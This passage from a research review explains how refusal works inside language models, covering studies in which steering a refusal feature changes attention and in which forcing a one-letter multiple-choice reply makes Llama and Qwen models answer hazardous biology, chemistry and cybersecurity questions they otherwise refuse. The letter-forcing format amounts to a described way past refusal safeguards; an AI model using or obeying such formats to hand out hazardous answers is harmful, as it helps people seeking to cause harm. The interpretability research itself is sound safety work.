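Goel and colleagues then tested the attribution of attention scores directly. Turning down the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, and changing only the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. Turning down harm detection on the right answer didn't consistently help, but turning it up on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. The work, which they present as preliminary, suggests that a refusal signal can act by changing where middle-layer heads attend, well before late layers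 produce any words. The base model answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement present, so the effect appeared during post-training.

In other cases, the question format overrides refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When given four options and told to reply with a letter, the models almost never refused, even on questions they mostly refused when asked without options. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the other questions. Unlike Goel and colleagues' prompts, these questions didn't state that the user intended harm.

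The instruction mattered more than the options. Llama usually began its refusals with "I". On questions it usually refused in open form, the probability of "I" as the first word was about 50% when the prompt contained the options without the instruction. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 5%. The instruction had the same effect in the system prompt as in the user's message.

Epifantsev and colleagues tracked the competing tokens with a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer.

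| Measurement | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter rises sharply | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Refusal word builds up in open form | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |
| Refusal direction is strongest | Layer 11 | Layer 16 |

In Llama, the usually refused questions also produced activations about a third as similar to the refusal direction when asked in multiple-choice form as when asked in open form. The difference was much smaller in Qwen. These lens and similarity readings show when the signals appear, but not whether choosing a letter prevents refusal.

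To test that, Epifantsev and colleagues used direct attribution to find the heads that most promote the four answer letters, mainly in layers 24–31 of Llama. Removing the top ten lowered the probability of the correct letter from 77% to about 65% and raised the probability of "I" from under 1% to about 5%. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, the probability of "I" did not recover.

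They take the Llama result as evidence that selecting an answer competes with refusal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing heads that promote all four letters raises the probability of every other token, including "I". Comparing "I" with a neutral opening such as "The" would show whether refusal itself became stronger. These heads also can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal direction is already weak at layer 11, and heads in layers 24–31 can't affect an earlier layer. The instruction must therefore change the refusal signal before the heads that write the letter run.
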